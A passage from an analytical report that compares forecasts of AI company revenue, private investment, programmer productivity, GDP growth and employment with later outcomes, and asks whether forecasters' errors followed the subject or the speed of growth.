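| *AI 2027* | OpenAI, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | −0.2 |
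| Cotra | Three companies, end of 2026 | $110 billion | About $131 billion, without xAI | −0.3 |
| Conference attendees | OpenAI, end of 2026 | $30 billion | About $50 billion | −0.7 |
| *AI 2027* | Leading company, 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion (Anthropic) | −0.6 |

The last three rows are provisional because the year has not ended. All six forecasts were too low, but the errors are not independent because they all involve two companies that did unexpectedly well. A forecaster who underestimated Anthropic in one row was bound to underestimate it in others. AI Digest ran its survey again in January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and December's revenue will determine the answer to the new question.

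Forecasters can also overestimate revenue by assuming that recent growth will continue. In late August, You and Bye estimated that the two companies' combined revenue had grown since January at a rate of 7.5-fold a year, to $105 billion. At that rate it would reach about $220 billion by the end of December, which now looks unattainable. They had noticed that growth might already be slowing, since revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of the year and then took around four months to double again. A forecast based on the slower growth of 2025 would have been about $143 billion, much closer to the present total.

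### Who missed

None of these forecasters was cautious in this report's sense. *AI 2027* forecast fast progress, as did Cotra and the volunteers, and most of the conference attendees had started AI companies. Their errors show that people enthusiastic about AI can still forecast too low, but not how superforecasters would have done.

A forecast that revenue would stay at $6.4 billion through 2025 would have been too low by a factor of almost five. The volunteers' forecast was also too low, so anyone who expected less revenue than they did was further from the outcome. To do better than the volunteers, a cautious forecaster would have had to predict faster growth than people who thought AI might soon do every job, which is possible but would be unusual for someone cautious.

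Superforecasters have published few revenue forecasts that can test this. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) asked the same question as the AI Digest survey but drew only 13 forecasters. Their late estimate of $29.8 billion was very close to the outcome, but Metaculus forecasters can update until a question closes, and by then most of the year's growth was already in the news. At one point, only two people had answered another Metaculus question about revenue in 2027, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025).

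The companies' own plans are the closest thing to conservative revenue forecasts, because a company that expects too much revenue may buy computing power it can't pay for. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2-fold in 2026 and that Anthropic projected fourfold growth or less, both below the trend. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown ninefold by the end of October. Even a month before the second quarter ended, Anthropic underestimated its revenue for that quarter. It expected $10.9 billion, according to Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, and took in $11.6 billion.

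In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Lee gave an 80% chance that both companies would meet their revenue goals for the year. OpenAI's goal was $30 billion, which it should pass comfortably. It brought in nearly $17 billion in the second and third quarters and would add about $12 billion in the fourth at the current rate, so it would need only about $1 billion from the first. But its annualized revenue at the end of November was about 20% below the company's more recent expectations, a shortfall Forlini attributes at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

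People with the best information erred in both directions within one year, and Anthropic's underestimate was the larger error. They had inside knowledge of contracts and prices but could not predict which company's models programmers would prefer six months later.

### Private investment

The LEAP panel forecast investment, which makes it a better test of cautious opinion than the revenue surveys. Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of $260 billion a year in private AI investment by 2030. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round, a quarter of that annual amount.

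That suggests the forecast was too low for the next few years, though it could still be right for 2030. A few very large deals now dominate private funding, so the total can fall as abruptly as it rose. It may also fall as the largest companies go public. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and OpenAI plans to do so in 2027, and money they raise on the stock market after listing would not count as private investment.

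Investment is also a poor measure of adoption because it depends on what investors expect, and some of it comes from companies that sell to AI developers. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it cloud computing, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as payment. Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

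### Why revenue grew faster than use

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 16-fold between the end of 2024 and August 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1% to 5.3%, an increase of less than a third. The two figures cover different people, since the companies sell worldwide and to consumers as well as businesses, but no plausible difference in coverage would explain so large a gap.

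Revenue depends on how many people use AI, how much each person uses, and the price. The number of users has grown, but not nearly enough to explain the increase in revenue. The share of American workers who used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from about 28% to 39%. Price changes have, if anything, reduced revenue growth. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Most of the growth must therefore have come from customers who buy much more than customers used to.

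Programmers are the clearest example. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the biggest driver of its growth. Coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, according to You and Bye. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for the amount of text and code its models process, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A customer who starts giving agents longer jobs can therefore spend many times more without hiring anyone or adding a user.

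Suppose an office worker pays $20 a month for a chatbot and a programmer spends $1,000 a month on coding agents. The programmer brings in 50 times as much revenue, but a survey of workers counts each of them as one user. The survey also wouldn't count the hours an agent works while the programmer is asleep. A large increase in AI's output could therefore raise revenue a lot while barely raising assisted work hours.

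The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. That is still a small number in an economy with millions of firms. This rapid growth is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion, because a small part of the economy can buy enormous amounts of AI while most workplaces change slowly.

The timing fits Patel's explanation somewhat better. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, and its annualized revenue reached $1 billion in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth then slowed to threefold in 2024, and sped up again when coding agents improved. If each new ability leads to a surge in spending, as You and Bye think possible, then slow adoption in other jobs may partly reflect abilities that AI still lacks. But coding had unusually few institutional barriers, so the same jump in ability might increase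 revenue much more slowly in medicine or law.

"Adoption" is too broad a term for judging cautious forecasters. The experts' low forecast of work hours has been fairly accurate, while revenue forecasts from much more optimistic people were far too low. Someone could have been right that most workers would use AI lightly and completely wrong about how much the heaviest users would spend.

### Whether the revenue will last

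A sceptic could argue that the revenue forecasts were sensible and that current revenue won't last. On this view, companies are spending heavily on trials because they fear being left behind, and AI developers are using investors' money to sell below cost. When the trials disappoint or the money runs out, revenue will fall towards what cautious forecasters expected.

There were good reasons to worry at the end of 2025. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $830 billion, about 40 times its annualized revenue, though it was far from profitable. Some of those reasons remain. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, nearly as much as its current annualized revenue, and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue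 surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) describes investors growing more nervous about the sums going into AI.

Anthropic's customers are paying for most of what it costs to serve them and to develop the next model, so the company is not giving its product away. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million on sales of $17 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company blames the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice and high prices. It also took a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, it made a profit of 15% of revenue.

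Valuations have also risen more slowly than revenue. *AI 2027* imagined a leading company worth $2.5 trillion in 2026 with annualized revenue of $55 billion. When investors put $65 billion into Anthropic, they valued it at $965 billion, about 19 times the $50 billion in annualized revenue it expected to pass that summer. That multiple is high, but it is half the one that raised concern in Transformer. The multiple would have risen in a bubble where prices ran ahead of sales.

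Trial spending is harder to rule out. Accounts show how much customers paid but not whether they got their money's worth, and customers who pay by use can stop immediately. Anthropic warns investors that its growth will slow, possibly sharply, and its quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. OpenAI's two flat months also suggest that customers have little loyalty to one supplier. Total spending on AI was still growing, however, as Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about $10 billion in October alone.

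The forecasts for 2025 were about revenue at a particular date, so a later crash would not make them more accurate. It would matter for longer forecasts and for the claim that AI has become as useful as its sales imply. Transformer cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI companies will need $2 trillion a year in combined revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power they are expected to want. An estimate cited by You and Bye has the whole generative AI market approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. The market would have to grow by about 70% a year to reach $2 trillion by the end of 2030. That is far slower than its recent growth but much faster than the largest technology companies' recent growth of 20–30% a year.

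## Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity and jobs against outcomes

Much of the growth in AI revenue comes from programmers, whose employers presumably expect them to get more done. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can finish, ran an experiment to see whether AI made programmers faster. It also asked experts to forecast the result, which makes the experiment the clearest test so far of forecasts about AI's impact.

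### A trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bug fixes, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task.

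The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available between February and June 2025. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise those counts by making code longer or splitting one job into several. METR avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI, and then measuring the time each one took.

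| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers themselves | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Result | +19% |

The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so every group got both the direction and the size of the effect wrong. The economists, mostly academics and doctoral students from leading departments, missed by 58 percentage points. METR paid the experts up to $50 each for accuracy. Under its formula, an economist who gave the group's figure would have earned about $18, and someone who predicted no effect would have earned about $49.

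METR did not choose these experts for their forecasting records, and it did not survey superforecasters as a group. A forecaster who predicted no change would have done better than any of the experts, but one who took a base rate from earlier studies might have done as badly as they did. Two earlier experiments had found that programmers finished set tasks 21% and 56% faster with AI, and field studies had found gains in output of 14% to 51%. Few researchers had studied experts working on code they already knew well, although less experienced workers had usually gained most from AI, which was a hint that such experts might gain less.

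Becker and colleagues considered 20 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, and found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six. Many of the contributing features were specific to this setting, so the result is weak evidence about beginners or people working on small new programs. The economist Anders Humlum similarly told Fortune that many real tasks "are not as easy as just typing into ChatGPT".

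After finishing the tasks, the developers still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had slowed them down by nearly that much. Their mistake matters more widely because much of the other evidence on AI and productivity comes from asking people how much time it saves them.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with better tools and more developers (57, including ten from the first trial). METR (2026) now considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had come to depend on AI. More of them refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from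 $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

The raw results still moved towards a speed-up. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the trial lost the developers and tasks that stood to gain most. METR also believes AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, based largely on conversations with participants.

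Task times were also hard to measure because some developers now started an AI agent on one task and worked on another while they waited.

The experts' forecast of 38–39% less time is just outside the returning developers' interval, so the experts may have been roughly right about 2026 and wrong only about early 2025. If so, the forecaster who predicted no effect was closest for early 2025, but the correct answer changed within about a year. This can't be confirmed from the second trial, because the developers who would have shown the largest gains did not take part.

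METR has since turned to survey evidence, which is easier to collect. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They reported smaller median increases in the value of their work, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question's wording. Value can rise by less than speed because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For instance, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project doesn't need one.

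These workers also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The two groups did different work, but the contrast is a reason to doubt the estimates. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains of any group, which is another reason for doubt. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value.

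A third method uses records of what people did. METR (2026) used January 2026 logs from seven of its technical staff to estimate that tasks done with the coding agent Claude Code would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The researcher who made the estimate calls it a soft upper bound on the real gain and thinks the true effect on productivity is much smaller.

The surveyed workers forecast that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. They are enthusiastic AI users, and half of them regularly use Claude Code. Their forecast is the next one about AI's effect on technical work to come due. Unless METR finds a better measure by then, it will have to check the forecast against another round of self-reports.

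### Growth forecasts for the whole economy

Forecasts for the national economy are easier to check because government statisticians publish the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the US economy collected forecasts of GDP growth, labour force participation and total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain. "Rapid progress" in the table is a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

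| Median forecast | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Official baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.9–2.1% in most forecasts |
| The same, with rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity, five years to 2030 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| The same, with rapid progress | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% | |
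| Labour force participation, start of 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| The same, with rapid progress | About 59% | 60% | 59% | |

The baselines for productivity and participation are averages of the Congressional Budget Office's projections for 2025 to 2029. For GDP, Karger and colleagues compared their results with nine other forecasts from bodies such as the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund and Goldman Sachs. Only the White House budget office's forecast, 2.8%, was higher than 2.5%. The most cautious forecasters of growth were therefore mostly official agencies and banks.

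Superforecasters stayed closest to the status quo on the other two measures. Total factor productivity had been growing at 0.97% a year, and they expected 1.0%. They forecast participation of 62.0%, the level it had already fallen to by February 2026, when the survey closed, from 62.6% in January 2025. Economists expected AI to have a somewhat larger but still small effect. Their forecast implies that total factor productivity growth would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.65 points in the IT boom of the late 1990s.

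Most of the fall in participation that economists expected is unrelated to AI. They forecast 61.5% for 2030 even in the slow-progress scenario, because the population is ageing. AI's effect is larger by 2050, when they forecast 59.2% with slow progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. That 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million workers in a population of about 270 million people aged 16 and over, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million.

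The economists were also more worried than their median forecast suggests. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges of uncertainty, they found about a one-in-seven chance that rapid progress would push participation below 45% by 2050. Participation has never been close to that low in the modern United States.

### AI's part in productivity growth

Two economists' estimates are more specific than the survey because they isolate AI's contribution. In 2024 Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, published by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, uses the same method but estimates a larger effect. It puts AI's contribution at 0.01 points in 2025, 0.09 in 2027, 0.18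 in 2030 and about 0.2 at its peak in 2032. It projects that productivity and GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 than they would be without AI.

The method multiplies four numbers: the share of the economy's work that AI could do, the fraction of that work worth automating, the saving in labour costs, and labour's share of the cost. Arnon uses 40% for the first and 23% for the second, so AI eventually affects about 9% of GDP. Published experiments suggest a labour saving of about 25%, which would make the long-run gain about 2.3% before the adjustment for labour's share. He expects the affected share of GDP to grow to 15% and the saving to 40%. These would give a gain of 6% before the adjustment, which is consistent with his projection of 3.7% by 2075. He then spreads the gain over time, using the adoption of personal computers, the internet and other technologies as a guide.

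Acemoglu's estimate is lower partly because he counts only 20% of the economy as exposed to AI. He and Arnon used the same ratings of how much of each task a language model could do. One category, scored 0.5, covers tasks of which AI could do between 50% and 90%. Acemoglu took the score to mean half the work, so he left those tasks out, while Arnon counts them at 70%. This difference accounts for much of the gap between their forecasts.

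Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour over ten years in the most exposed countries, far more than either of the two forecasts above.

US productivity growth has been unremarkable so far. Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It rose 1.9% in the preceding year, according to preliminary figures in the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth was faster in the third quarters alone, at an annual rate of 4.9% in 2025 and 3.6% in 2026. The 2026 rate is from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But an annual rate for one quarter shows how much productivity would grow if that quarter's pace continued for a year, and the 4.9%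 quarter came at the end of a year in which productivity rose only 1.9%.

Acemoglu and Arnon forecast total factor productivity, so growth in output per hour can't be used to check their forecasts directly. Output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment, a gain that total factor productivity leaves out, and American companies have been spending heavily on data centres.

Productivity can also rise for many reasons other than AI. When sales pick up, firms usually get more work from their existing staff before they hire, so productivity rises in a boom and falls back afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley's economists thought much of the 2025 surge was cyclical. The Productivity Institute suggests several more reasons why firms may have tried to manage with fewer workers that year, including uncertainty over tariffs, limits on immigration and deep cuts to the federal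 workforce, which made government contractors cautious about hiring.

Annual growth rose by 0.2 points between the two years from all causes combined, which equals the peak contribution Arnon expects from AI. Nobody could detect an effect as small as his estimate for 2025, or Acemoglu's, in data that vary this much. The top of the OECD's range would be easier to see, since if AI had added 1.3 points in the past year, growth from all other sources would have been only 0.8%. But the OECD estimate is a ten-year average, and most of the gain could come later.

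Data on use don't settle the matter either. Generative AI assisted 5.3% of US work hours in August 2026, but a rough calculation shows that any estimate of the time saved depends on what one assumes about those hours. The calculation spreads the saving evenly over the three and three-quarter years since ChatGPT's release.

| Assumed effect of AI on assisted work | Saving, as share of all work hours | Per year |
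|---|---|---|
| 19% slower (METR's first trial) | −0.8% | −0.2 points |
| A quarter less time (Arnon's average) | 1.8% | 0.5 points |
| Three times as fast (METR's survey) | 10.6% | 2.8 points |

The last row can't be true of American work in general, because it exceeds total productivity growth. The technical workers who gave that answer may be right about themselves, but they are a small minority. The middle row is reasonable, though far above Arnon's own estimate for 2025. Both could be right, because time saved doesn't always become extra output. A worker who finishes a report early may start another or go home.

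In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The same executives forecast an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly 0.5 points a year. That is several times what Acemoglu or Arnon would predict, and these executives' industries have previously overestimated how soon AI would arrive.

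### Forecasts of job losses

The most alarming forecast of job losses comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested in 2025 that AI could raise US unemployment to 10–20% within five years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicts that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear, and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase says that AI will eliminate jobs, but neither gave a number or date against which to check his forecast.

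Economists do not expect unemployment to reach 10%, even if AI advances quickly. Their forecast for the rapid-progress scenario was 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. They also expected more people to leave the labour force, and people who have stopped looking for work do not count as unemployed. The economy could therefore lose many jobs without unemployment reaching 10%, in which case Amodei's forecast would be wrong as worded.

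The LEAP panel forecast that white-collar employment would grow 2% from 2025 to 2030. The economists in the other survey made a similar forecast. They expected white-collar workers to rise from 20.4% of the labour force to 21.0% by 2030, but they also expected labour force participation to fall. White-collar workers would therefore remain about 12.8% of all adults, and their number would grow only as fast as the population.

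If AI progress is rapid, superforecasters expect white-collar work to shrink more than AI specialists or economists do. They forecast that it will fall to 16% of the labour force by 2050, compared with 18% for AI specialists and about 20% for economists. Their mild forecasts for 2030 therefore do not come from a belief that office jobs are safe no matter what AI can do.

LEAP's panel also forecast junior hiring at the 15 largest technology companies. People with no more than a year's experience made up 7% of new hires when the panel answered in late 2025, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert expected the share to stay near 7% and to reach only 7.8% by 2040, while the median superforecaster expected it to recover to 10%. A cautious forecaster could anchor on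 the status quo and say 7%, or rely on the longer record and expect a return towards 15%. Some panelists blamed AI for the low level and others blamed the economy, so an accurate forecast would not show who understood the cause.

Very few of the forecasts in this area have reached their dates.

| Forecast | Who made it | Target date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers take 38–39% less time with AI | Economists and machine-learning experts | 2025 | Resolved, far too high |
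| Programmers take 24% less time with AI | The programmers in the trial | 2025 | Resolved, too high |
| Junior share of technology hires stays near 7% | LEAP experts | First date is end of 2026 | Open |
| AI makes technical work 2.5 times as valuable | Technical workers | March 2027 | Open |
| AI raises firms' productivity by 1.4% | Executives | Three years after the survey | Open |
| GDP grows 2.5% a year | Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters | 2025–2029 | Open |
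| Participation of 61% or 62% | Economists (61%), superforecasters (62%) | Start of 2030 | Open; 62.0% in February 2026 |
| White-collar employment grows 2% | LEAP panel | 2030 | Open |
| Unemployment reaches 10–20% | Amodei | 2030 | Open |
| AI adds 0.18 points to productivity growth | Arnon | 2030 | Open, and hard to measure |
| AI adds 0.07 points a year | Acemoglu | Mid-2030s | Open, and hard to measure |

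The forecasts that proved too high came from people who were not selected for caution. Most of the cautious forecasts run to 2030, and several predict so little change that they would look accurate in any ordinary year. They will deserve credit only if AI turns out to be able to do much of people's work and the economy still barely changes. Amodei's forecast has more than three years left and has not been proved wrong, but none of the broad evidence on jobs so far supports it.

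### Employment since ChatGPT

One way to look for job losses from AI is to check whether people are moving out of the occupations it could most easily do. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market. Payroll records extend that finding to June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

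That may be a mild slowdown in exposed work, but it is far from mass displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers show no comparable gap.

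The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and less from people losing their jobs. Base pay hardly changed. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Where they use it more as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

The gap is also growing, though by less than the headlines suggest. The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline, but it used a statistical model that adjusted for how each firm was doing. On the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now use, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. After they improved their data, the older model still showed a decline, but its estimates depended more on the details of the method.

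#### Is AI the cause?

Higher interest rates were an early rival explanation, because they hit technology companies just as ChatGPT appeared. That explanation now looks weaker, because the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. The gap is not simply a correction of pandemic hiring either. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) notes that exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, before the decline began.

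Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar levels of schooling, so part of it may reflect a poor market for graduates in general. But AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, and if it replaces that knowledge first, it would hurt graduates. Adjusting for education would then remove some of the effect the researchers are looking for.

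The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The ADP sample leans towards large firms and AI-exposed occupations, and it includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout. However, Census Bureau records show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry.

The most direct challenge comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in early-career employment, but the decline was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI than at firms that had not. If AI were replacing young workers, the decline should be larger at the firms using it, so the finding counts against the simplest version of that explanation, though it doesn't rule AI out. A firm might stop hiring juniors before it adopts AI because it expects to need fewer of them soon, and the firms that adopt AI may be ones that were already growing. The economist J. Scott Davis adds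 that employment in exposed US sectors has lagged since late 2022 but wages there have not fallen, although a simple drop in demand for workers would be expected to lower them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and say they have not estimated AI's causal effect. The evidence shows that young people in these occupations have fared worse. AI may well be part of the cause, but nobody knows how large a part.

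Forecasters could not express an expectation like this one in answers about national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are a small part of the labour force, so their employment could fall much further without moving the participation rate by a full percentage point. Only one question came close to asking who would gain and lose, and the economists' answers did not suggest that they foresaw this. Each economist ranked ten groups of occupations by expected job growth to 2030, and the rankings showed no relationship to the occupations' exposure to AI. The economists were more pessimistic about factory and building trades than about office jobs.

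## Whether errors follow the subject or the kind of quantity forecast

Forecasts of what AI can do were often too low, but so were forecasts of AI revenue, a measure of adoption. The subject of a question may therefore matter less than how fast the quantity was changing. If so, a forecaster who stays near the status quo does well on anything that changes slowly and badly on anything that grows fast. Benchmark scores happened to be rising quickly, while employment and GDP were not.

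The table lists nine forecasts from the earlier sections, ordered from the fastest-growing quantity to the slowest. Most errors are log errors, where −1 means the forecast was half the outcome. Asterisks mark forecasts for dates that have not yet arrived. The errors for these forecasts assume that AI will manage six-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, as Todd expects, and that Waymo keeps growing at its recent rate.

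| Quantity | Subject | Forecaster | Horizon | Yearly growth: expected / actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software task length, end of 2026* | Capability | LEAP superforecasters | 8 months | 3.4× / about 7× | −0.8 |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | Adoption | AI Digest volunteers | 1 year | 3.4× / 4.8× | −0.9 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Capability | AI Digest volunteers | 1 year | 1.7× / 1.7× | −1 point |
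| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Capability | LEAP experts | About 5 months | – / 1.7× | −9 points |
| Driverless share of ride-hailing, 2027* | Adoption | LEAP superforecasters | Over 2 years | 2.1× / 1.6× | +1.2 |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem, end of 2025 | Impact | AI Digest volunteers | 1 year | 4–5× / 1.5× | +1.7 |
| Work hours assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Adoption | LEAP experts | About half a year | 2× / 1.3× | −0.5 |
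| Share of firms using AI, early 2024 | Adoption | US firms | 6 months | 1.6× / 1.3× | +0.1 |
| Speed of experienced programmers using AI, early 2025 | Impact | Economists | Under a year | – | +1.0 |

FrontierMath errors are in percentage points, and the growth figures start from the 24% that OpenAI's o3 scored in December 2024.

The subject of a question predicts these errors poorly. Two of the four adoption forecasts were too low and two were too high. How fast a quantity grew is a better predictor, since forecasters underestimated the two fastest-growing quantities by nearly half and erred in both directions on the slower ones.

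Revenue and work hours both measure how much people use AI, but in 2025 revenue grew almost fivefold while AI-assisted work hours grew by about a third. The revenue forecast was further off, even though it came from volunteers who expected AI to advance very quickly. They underestimated revenue growth, whereas the LEAP experts overestimated growth in work hours, expecting them to double. The experts' forecast came out low only because they started from too low a baseline.

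Comparing different groups is risky, but the AI Digest volunteers forecast both public concern and revenue in one survey with one target date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The starting figure was about 0.4% and the outcome was 0.625%. The volunteers therefore overestimated growth in public concern, while they underestimated growth in revenue. Neither question was about capability. Epoch AI suspects that many of them just picked a round number for public concern, which makes that error less informative.

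Excluding FrontierMath, five forecasts have both expected and actual growth figures. The expected rates ranged from 1.6-fold to 3.4-fold a year, while the actual rates ranged from 1.3-fold to about sevenfold. The forecasters put the five quantities in roughly the right order, but their expected growth rates were too close together. They seem to have expected fairly rapid growth from almost anything to do with AI, which was too much for driverless taxis and too little for revenue. Status-quo anchoring alone would have made all their growth forecasts too low.

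### Why the table cannot settle it

Ordering the forecasts by how fast each quantity later grew biases the comparison. Quantities reach the top of the table partly because they grew unexpectedly fast, so even well-judged forecasts of them will tend to look low. It is fairer to order them by the growth that forecasters could already see. Revenue and task length still rank high on that basis, because both were already growing more than threefold a year, but they are only two cases.

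The choice of benchmarks also makes forecasters look worse on capability. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a survey meant to track key markers of progress in what might be a pivotal year. Organisers with that aim choose tests on which scores are rising and can rise further. They have little reason to include tests on which AI has made no progress for years, where forecasters who predicted no change would have done well.

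Most of the forecasts that have reached their dates were also for a year ahead or less, which leaves little time for a wrong growth rate to compound. The volunteers underestimated the yearly growth factor for revenue by a factor of 1.4. The same mistake repeated for five years would make a forecast too low by a factor of almost six.

Superforecasters made only two of the nine forecasts. Their forecast for task length was too low, and their forecast for driverless taxis looks too high. Both explanations predict these errors, because task length is a capability and was also growing much faster than driverless taxis. The table omits the superforecasters' large misses on the benchmarks in the 2022 tournament because the published results give the probability of each outcome but not the size of the error.

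### The same forecasters on other subjects

The 2022 tournament also included questions about climate technology, where participants made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon capture, the superforecasters' forecast was 32 times the actual amount and the experts' was 60 times. These carbon capture errors, of five and almost six doublings, are far larger than any in the table.

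The forecasters who underestimated the chance of AI's benchmark results were not sceptical of all new technology. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, so their caution was not evidence that they knew which field would change.

The climate results don't rule out the subject as an explanation, though. Carbon-capture plants need sites, permits and money, much as driverless taxis need depots and regulators' approval, and forecasters overestimated both, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The important distinction may be between things companies can expand by adding computing power and things they have to build and license one place at a time. Revenue from coding agents would then be in the same group as the benchmarks.

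For *Forecasting Our World in Data*, Metaculus asked members of the public and a small group of its most accurate forecasters to forecast 30 measures of global progress. Around the start of 2023, the small group's median forecast for world population in 2025 was 8.18 billion, compared with an estimate of about 8.2 billion. Its forecast for carbon dioxide emissions was almost exact.

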